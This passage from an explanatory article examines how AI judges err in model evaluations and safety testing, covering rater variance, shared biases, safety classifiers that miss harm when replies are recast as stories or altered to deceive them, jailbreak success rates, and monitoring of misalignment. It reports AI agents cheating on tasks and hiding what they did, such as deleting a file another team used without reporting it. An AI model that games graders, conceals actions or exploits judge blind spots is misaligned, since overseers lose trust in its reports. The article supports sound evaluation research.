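A developer with several judges can also cancel out their differences through the way it assigns replies to them. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that judge 1 scores the first reply, judge 2 the second and so on, with the prompts in random order. Each judge then scores an equal share of the replies, and the average score reflects the panel's average severity, plus noise.

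They compare three ways to spend B scores on each of n prompts when there are K judges. Let G be the variance between replies that the same model gives to the same prompt, J the variance between the judges' average scores, and E everything else. Leaving aside differences between prompts, the variance of a model's benchmark score is:

- (KG + E) / nB if every judge scores every reply
- (G + J + E) / nB if a random judge scores each reply
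- (G + E) / nB if the judges rotate

If all five judges score every reply, five scores cover only one reply, so the result depends heavily on whether that reply was typical. Assigning one judge to each reply at random covers five replies with the same number of scores, but may use the harshest judge too often. Rotating the judges also covers five replies, and it uses each judge equally often.

On MT-Bench, five models answered 80 questions and judged the answers. Zhu and colleagues drew repeated samples with five scores per question and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed in 51% of samples with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% when all five scored every answer, and 20% with rotation.

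Rotation removes average severity, but a judge's unusual reaction to a particular reply stays in E. With one score per reply, the developer can't see how judges disagree about the same reply. Success here is measured by agreement with the panel, and Zhu and colleagues note that any bias common to all the judges becomes part of the panel's average.

### Why a shared error looks like quality

The same is true of the Rasch model and generalizability theory. Suppose that judge j gives output i the score

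xᵢⱼ = qᵢ + cᵢ − sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where q is the output's true quality, s is the judge's severity and e is noise. The new term, c, is an error that every judge makes on that output. For example, all the judges might give one reply an extra point because it is long.

Now define q\*ᵢ as qᵢ + cᵢ. The equation becomes

xᵢⱼ = q\*ᵢ − sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

This is the standard model with q\* in place of q. Any set of scores that fits one equation fits the other equally well, so no analysis of the scores can separate q from c. If the analyst sets average severity to zero, the average score for output i is qᵢ + cᵢ plus the average noise. Adding judges reduces the noise but doesn't change c. Like halo that every judge shares, c can't be detected from the residuals either. The log-odds version works the same way, with θ + c in place of θ.

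A shared error also makes the scores look more reliable. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and each judge's own error 0.5, and all are unrelated. With three judges, a generalizability study would give a coefficient of 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5/3) = .90, but true quality would account for only 1 / (1.5 + 0.5/3) = .60 of the variance in the judges' average score. As more judges were added, the coefficient would approach 1, but true quality's share would never exceed .67.

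An error that is the same on every output moves the zero point. An error that affects all outputs on one criterion changes that criterion's estimated difficulty. In both cases, every judge can appear unbiased.

### Residuals that people and AI judges do not share

Shared errors also limit what an analyst can learn from residuals. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and AI judges have trouble with the same cases. They used SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 news summaries that eight people had scored on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, scored the same summaries. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the people's scores and another to the AI judges'.

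The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. For each summary and criterion, Cong and colleagues also calculated residual hardness, the average absolute value of the raters' residuals, which tends to be high when the raters disagree with one another. The two groups' residual hardness correlated at only .145.

Stronger judges and more expert people did not change this. The rank correlation between the seven largest models and the three expert raters was .69 for quality but only .09 for residual hardness. Adding a term for each rater's severity on each criterion did not change the conclusion either.

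Noise probably explains some of the gap between the two correlations. Noise in either measure lowers a correlation, and hardness for the experts is an average of only three residuals. Cong and colleagues report high reliability for the quality estimates (.86 for people and .95 for AI judges) but no equivalent figure for hardness.

The differences between criteria are clearer. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group of raters. For consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the AI judges and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the AI judges and 57% for people. Consistency requires checking a summary against its source, which may be especially difficult for small models.

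If a developer sends human reviewers only the outputs on which AI judges disagree, the reviewers will not see many of the cases that people disagree about, or any false claim that all the judges miss.

### When people make the same mistake

Human scores can reveal an error that all the AI judges share, but only if people don't make it too. If they do, the error cancels when the analyst compares the two sets of scores, as it does with biased reference raters, so calibrating the judges against people doesn't remove it.

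In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in five public collections used to test judges. Simple classifiers that saw only the surface form of two answers, such as their length, matched 55% to 67% of the labels. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The creators of RewardBench, another of the collections, had tried to control for length by making sure that the preferred answer was no longer than the rejected one. As a result, the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of pairs.

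Longer answers can be better, so these results don't prove that surface features swayed the voters. But a judge that relied on length would agree with many of the labels, and neither high agreement nor calibration would reveal that reliance. Chen and colleagues point out that methods that estimate a judge's error rates on a labelled set and then correct for them have the same problem, because any flaw in the labels carries over into the correction.

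Matched texts are a better test for shared errors. Chen and colleagues edited claims to go beyond the evidence, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves" or by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Other edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Three people decided which edits changed the meaning, and seven judges then assessed both the original and edited claims.

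The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. These figures depend on the cut-offs used to turn scores into verdicts, which Chen and colleagues set so that judges ignored at least 90% of harmless edits. All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. When an edit removed a hedge such as "may", verdicts changed only 21% of the time.

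A majority vote would not fix judges' failure to notice missing hedges. If three judges each had a 21% chance of noticing a missing hedge, and their errors were independent, a majority would notice it only 11% of the time.

The three annotators disagreed too often about edits that added length, partly because an extra explanatory phrase can also add a claim. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded those edits, so their study doesn't show whether the judges reward length itself.

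## What error remains in safety evaluations

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations.

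A release decision depends on the level of a model's score, a comparison on the gap between two models' scores, and training on which outputs score higher than others. The same error can therefore distort one decision without affecting another. For example, a judge that is too severe by the same amount on every output can push a safe model over a release limit without changing which of two models looks safer.

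### Two models and one judge

Suppose Model A gives harmful replies to 10% of test prompts and Model B to 12%. An AI judge classifies each reply as harmful or harmless. It correctly passes 95% of each model's harmless replies (its specificity). It catches 90% of Model A's harmful replies but only 70% of Model B's (its sensitivity), perhaps because Model B often presents harmful content as a story.

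For Model A, the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones, which comes to 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% of all replies. For Model B, the total is 8.4% + 4.4% = 12.8%, so Model B looks safer than Model A even though it is more harmful.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

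The judge's false-alarm rate in this case is 5%. If the developer measured the judge's sensitivity on an equal mix of harmful replies from both models, the result was 80%. Using that figure for both models still ranks them in the wrong order.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful replies | 10% | 12% |
| Rate the judge reports | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Corrected with 80% sensitivity for both | 11.3% | 10.4% |
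| Corrected with 90% for A and 70% for B | 10% | 12% |

The pooled correction can also make a release decision worse. With a limit of 11%, Model A should pass and Model B should fail. Without any correction, both fail. With the pooled correction, Model A fails and Model B passes, so both decisions are wrong.

Measuring each model's error rates takes a lot of human labels. Suppose people label 1,000 random replies from each model, and the judge scores so many more that its reported rates are almost exact. If the developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from the labels and applies the formula, the estimated difference between the models has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, while the true difference is only 2 points. Comparing the human labels directly gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so using the judge does not make the estimate more precise.

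The developer can get a more precise estimate from the same labels by estimating what share of flagged replies and what share of passed replies are harmful, then weighting the two shares by how often the judge flags and passes. This reduces the standard error to about 1.0. It requires people to read replies that the judge passed, which is the step developers are most tempted to skip. If the true rates were 0.10% and 0.12%, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain about one harmful reply, and no method could tell the models apart.

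### Style and missed harm

The 20-point gap in sensitivity is invented, but real judges have shown gaps of about that size. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four small safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each reply as a list, a news report or a story. A person who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of those labels, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the replies were.

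The judge from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, is a classifier that missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form, 14% as lists and 36% as stories. ShieldGemma missed 50% of the originals and 70% of the stories, while WildGuard missed 2% and 12%. LLaMA Guard 3 missed slightly fewer stories than originals but raised more false alarms. There were only 50 harmful replies, so the HarmBench classifier's increase of 24 percentage points is 12 replies, and the smaller changes could be noise.

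These error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. If Model A wrote only lists and Model B only stories, the HarmBench classifier would label about 23% of Model A's replies and 20% of Model B's as harmful, although the true rates are 10% and 12%.

Deliberate deception had a larger effect. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, but it missed every harmful reply after Eiras and colleagues altered them to mislead the judges.

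### People check 6,642 flagged replies

Rewriting replies is an artificial test, and *Know Thy Judge* left open how judges perform on the replies that attacks actually produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this a year later by running five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), with 3 or more counted as harmful. Four other judges classified the same replies: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

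Only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful by the human ratings. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts support 22%, and so does the remark that ratings became rarer from 1 to 5.)

The researchers tested the four judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of attack and model, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy depended on both the attack and the model. When the harmful requests were unaltered, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 27B's. The hardest attack to judge also varied from model to model, so correcting for the attack alone or the model alone would not be enough.

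Moving the judges' cut-offs would not have helped much. On Llama's replies, JailJudge had a .48 to .64 chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. Guessing would give .50.

A panel of judges didn't solve the problem either. On several of the 100 requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. If their errors were independent, each judge would be about as accurate on replies that the other three had misclassified as it was elsewhere. But for three of the judges, accuracy fell from between 51% and 59% to between 17% and 30% on those replies.

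Some of this drop may come from the labels, because a judge that is right appears to fail when the label is wrong. The researchers reviewed 90 labels and agreed with 95% of them. If about 5% of all the labels are wrong, mislabeled replies will be over-represented among those that every judge seems to get wrong. The labels also count an attempt to help as harmful even when the instructions would not work, and a judge with a narrower definition of harm would disagree for that reason alone.

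### A correction that reorders the attacks

Testers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. One correction for false alarms multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction.

This is good evidence that the reported ranking was unreliable, but weaker evidence for the corrected one. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the harm the judge missed. In the two-model example, it would give 9.0% for Model A and 8.4% for Model B, which is still the wrong order.

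The correction can also go too far when the judge flags several replies to one request. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the flags are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged replies is harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies before counting a success. But flags on the same request are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads a request may misread every reply to it.

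### How far the coin-flip result reaches

People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the study can show harm that the other four judges missed, but not harm that StrongREJECT missed. It also can't show how accurate any judge is on all outputs, because most replies to attacks are plain refusals, which the researchers left out.

Those refusals may explain part of the contrast with earlier studies, which reported high agreement between safety judges and people. If 900 of 1,000 replies are refusals that a judge correctly passes, and it judges only 55 of the other 100 correctly, its overall accuracy is still 95.5%.

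The four judges are also specialised classifiers from 2024, and *Know Thy Judge* had already tested two of them, LlamaGuard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. Current large models may well do better, but this study didn't test any.

The researchers also propose a benchmark of the 41 requests that are easiest for judges, which raises average accuracy from under 60% to 70%. That figure is probably too high, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Leaving out the hard requests could also remove the subtle harm that is most important to measure in a safety test.

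### Judges agree more about refusals than about harm

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve commercial models on two aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The defence score measures how well a model keeps refusing under repeated pressure. The harm score measures how usable the content is when a model does comply. GPT-4o-mini gave both scores, from 0 to 100. Five other AI judges and three human experts scored samples of the same material.

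| | Defence (high is safer) | Harm (high is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation with each other judge | Above .79 for four judges, .64 for one | .42 to .58 |
| Same, for the ranking of the twelve models against the five judges' average | .99 | .78 |
| GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation with the experts | .78 | .63 |
| GPT-4o-mini's average minus the experts' | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest model | 39.4 | 8.6 |

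Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on harm to subjective judgements of how usable instructions are. This is plausible because recognising a refusal is much easier, but the samples probably exaggerate the difference. For defence, they chose equal numbers of safe, borderline and unsafe dialogues, and this wide range raises correlations. The models' average harm scores were also close together, so small errors could change their ranking.

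GPT-4o-mini rated the models more leniently than the experts did on the defence scale, making them look safer, and more harshly on the harm scale, making them look more dangerous. A single severity estimate would average these two errors, which have opposite consequences for a release decision.

GPT-4o-mini's error on defence also varied with how safe it judged the dialogue to be. It scored the dialogues it called safe 17 points higher than the experts did, borderline ones 31 points higher and unsafe ones 40 points higher. If a developer subtracted the average gap of 23.8 points from every score, the unsafe dialogues would still score about 16 points too high. It called only eight dialogues unsafe, but random error in its scores can't explain the pattern, because that would make the gap largest where its scores were highest.

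Jin and colleagues conclude that the scores are suitable for ranking models but not for measuring absolute risk. This seems reasonable for defence, where the models are far apart and the judges agree on the order, but for harm even the ranking is doubtful. GPT-4o-mini's harm scores for GPT models were 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. That difference of 5 to 6 points is large when only 8.6 points separate the highest-scoring model from the lowest. Removing the difference would move GPT-5.4 from the fifth most harmful of the twelve models to eighth or ninth.

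The harm rubric gives points for complete and practical instructions, so a judge that overrates outputs from its own model family will also overrate how dangerous they are, making the family look worse.

The experts had rater effects too. One was consistently stricter and never used the top of the scale for harm.

### Selecting outputs with a judge

When a developer uses a judge to choose outputs, small differences in the judge's sensitivity can lead to large differences in how much harm remains. Suppose the developer collects replies from Models A and B as training examples and keeps only those that the judge passes. Among the replies kept, 1.2% of Model A's and 4.1% of Model B's are harmful. Model B's rate of harmful replies was 1.2 times Model A's before filtering and is 3.6 times Model A's afterwards.

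After a model is trained against a judge, the harm that remains is mostly the kind the judge tends to miss. Suppose 7.2% of Model B's replies are harmful plain instructions and 4.8% are harmful stories. The judge detects 90% of the instructions and 40% of the stories, so its overall sensitivity is 70%, as before. Suppose the developer then trains Model B to avoid whatever the judge flags, and harmful instructions fall to 3.6% of replies while harmful stories rise to 8.4%.

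| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 12% | 12% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 70% | 55% |
| Rate the judge reports | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Corrected with 70% sensitivity | 12% | 9.2% |

The model is as harmful as before, but the reported rate of harm has fallen. The correction makes this false improvement larger because it uses the judge's sensitivity for the old model. A developer who trains on a judge's scores therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again after training, even if the judge hasn't changed. Using a different judge for the final evaluation would help only if that judge can recognise the harmful stories.

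Random errors also distort results when replies are selected by score. If 100 equally good replies get scores that differ only by random noise, the highest-scoring one will typically seem about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. The same can happen when testers search for harm. In the coin-flip study, Best-of-N could collect up to 10,000 replies to one request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would flag about ten of the 10,000 even if none were harmful, and the attack would almost certainly count as a success.

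Different rater effects have different consequences in reinforcement learning. Many methods reward an attempt according to how it compares with other attempts at the same task, so a judge's constant severity cancels out. Centrality produces ties, which leave the model with little to learn from. If halo gives polite reports higher scores for honesty, the model can raise its reward by becoming more polite without becoming more honest.

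There is little direct evidence on how much judge error passes into trained models. InternetUA's news report on cheating agents, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that holds more widely, a grader that rewards cheating can do damage well beyond the tasks it grades.

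Developers may also want AI judges to select research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers in 60% of pairs, while human researchers would agree in an estimated 77%. With 92 pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. Baig and colleagues had removed pairs on which the researchers were less confident, so agreement on ordinary proposals would probably be lower for both people and models.

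### How published evaluations check their judges

As the two-model example shows, readers of a published model comparison need to know how often the judge misses harm and how often it raises false alarms for each model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, publishes results on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's front page defines the rates but gives no error rates for the grading.

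Some cheating is hard to recognise from the result alone. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A grader that checked only the free space would have passed the agent.

Almost no plausible grading error would reverse the order of Astra and Neon. Without false alarms, the grader would have to catch less than a tenth as large a share of Astra's cheating as of Neon's. The order of the two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, is much less secure. It would reverse if the grader caught 90% of Sol's cheating and 65% of Astra's, a gap only slightly larger than in the two-model example. False alarms also matter at such low rates. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.8% of honest runs would give a model that never cheats the same score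 as Astra.

Some developers publish error rates, but these may be measured against another AI's judgments. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that has Claude assess each of its own conversations for misuse. On Claude Fable 5, the tool caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

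If the classifier is the only reference, misuse that both AI systems miss doesn't count as an error, and misuse that only the self-assessment finds counts as a false positive. The second case is a practical concern, because the tool has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. When misuse is rare, even a 1% false positive rate can also produce more false positives than correct flags. If the classifier flags 100 of 100,000 conversations, the self-assessment will catch 78 of them and flag about 1,000 others.

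Known incidents are a better reference for measuring what a monitor misses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal use of models, in which an AI reviewer is one of several layers. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Recorded incidents have known answers, but they include only misbehaviour that someone has already noticed. Audits of current traffic can find new kinds of misses, as long as people also read cases the monitors passed.

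Checking for drift requires a record of what produced each score. In Watcher, a product from Apollo Research for monitoring AI agents, each score is stored with the exact version of the grader and the model that produced it. Editing a grader creates a new version, and the old scores stay attached to the old one. One transcript can also hold scores from several graders. An analyst could use these records to compare two versions on the same transcripts. The records would not reveal a change if a model's host updated the model without renaming it.

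Few of these checks measure specific rater effects. Jin and colleagues report GPT-4o-mini's severity compared with experts, and how it varied with the verdict and between model families. CAREBench reports leniency towards a judge's own family. A search found no developer's safety evaluation that measures halo between its criteria or fits a many-facet Rasch model to its judges' scores, though developers may have done so without publishing it.

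Jin and colleagues fitted a Rasch-type model to twelve models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key and need no judge. They didn't fit one to the scores from their AI judges and experts, where rater effects could change the results. Rater models have mostly appeared in separate studies, such as Sachdeva and Boudol's analysis of hate-speech judges and Messing's breakdown of variance in AILuminate.

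Outside reviewers can check a judge only if they can see what it scored. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of the company's automated monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the written report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not rescore the transcripts.

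Some reviewers are now getting more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which the research group's staff will work at OpenAI and study how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire will also take part in the programme, which covers safeguards and monitoring as well as alignment. If these teams can have people label a random sample of the replies that OpenAI's judges passed, they could estimate how much harm the judges miss in each model.
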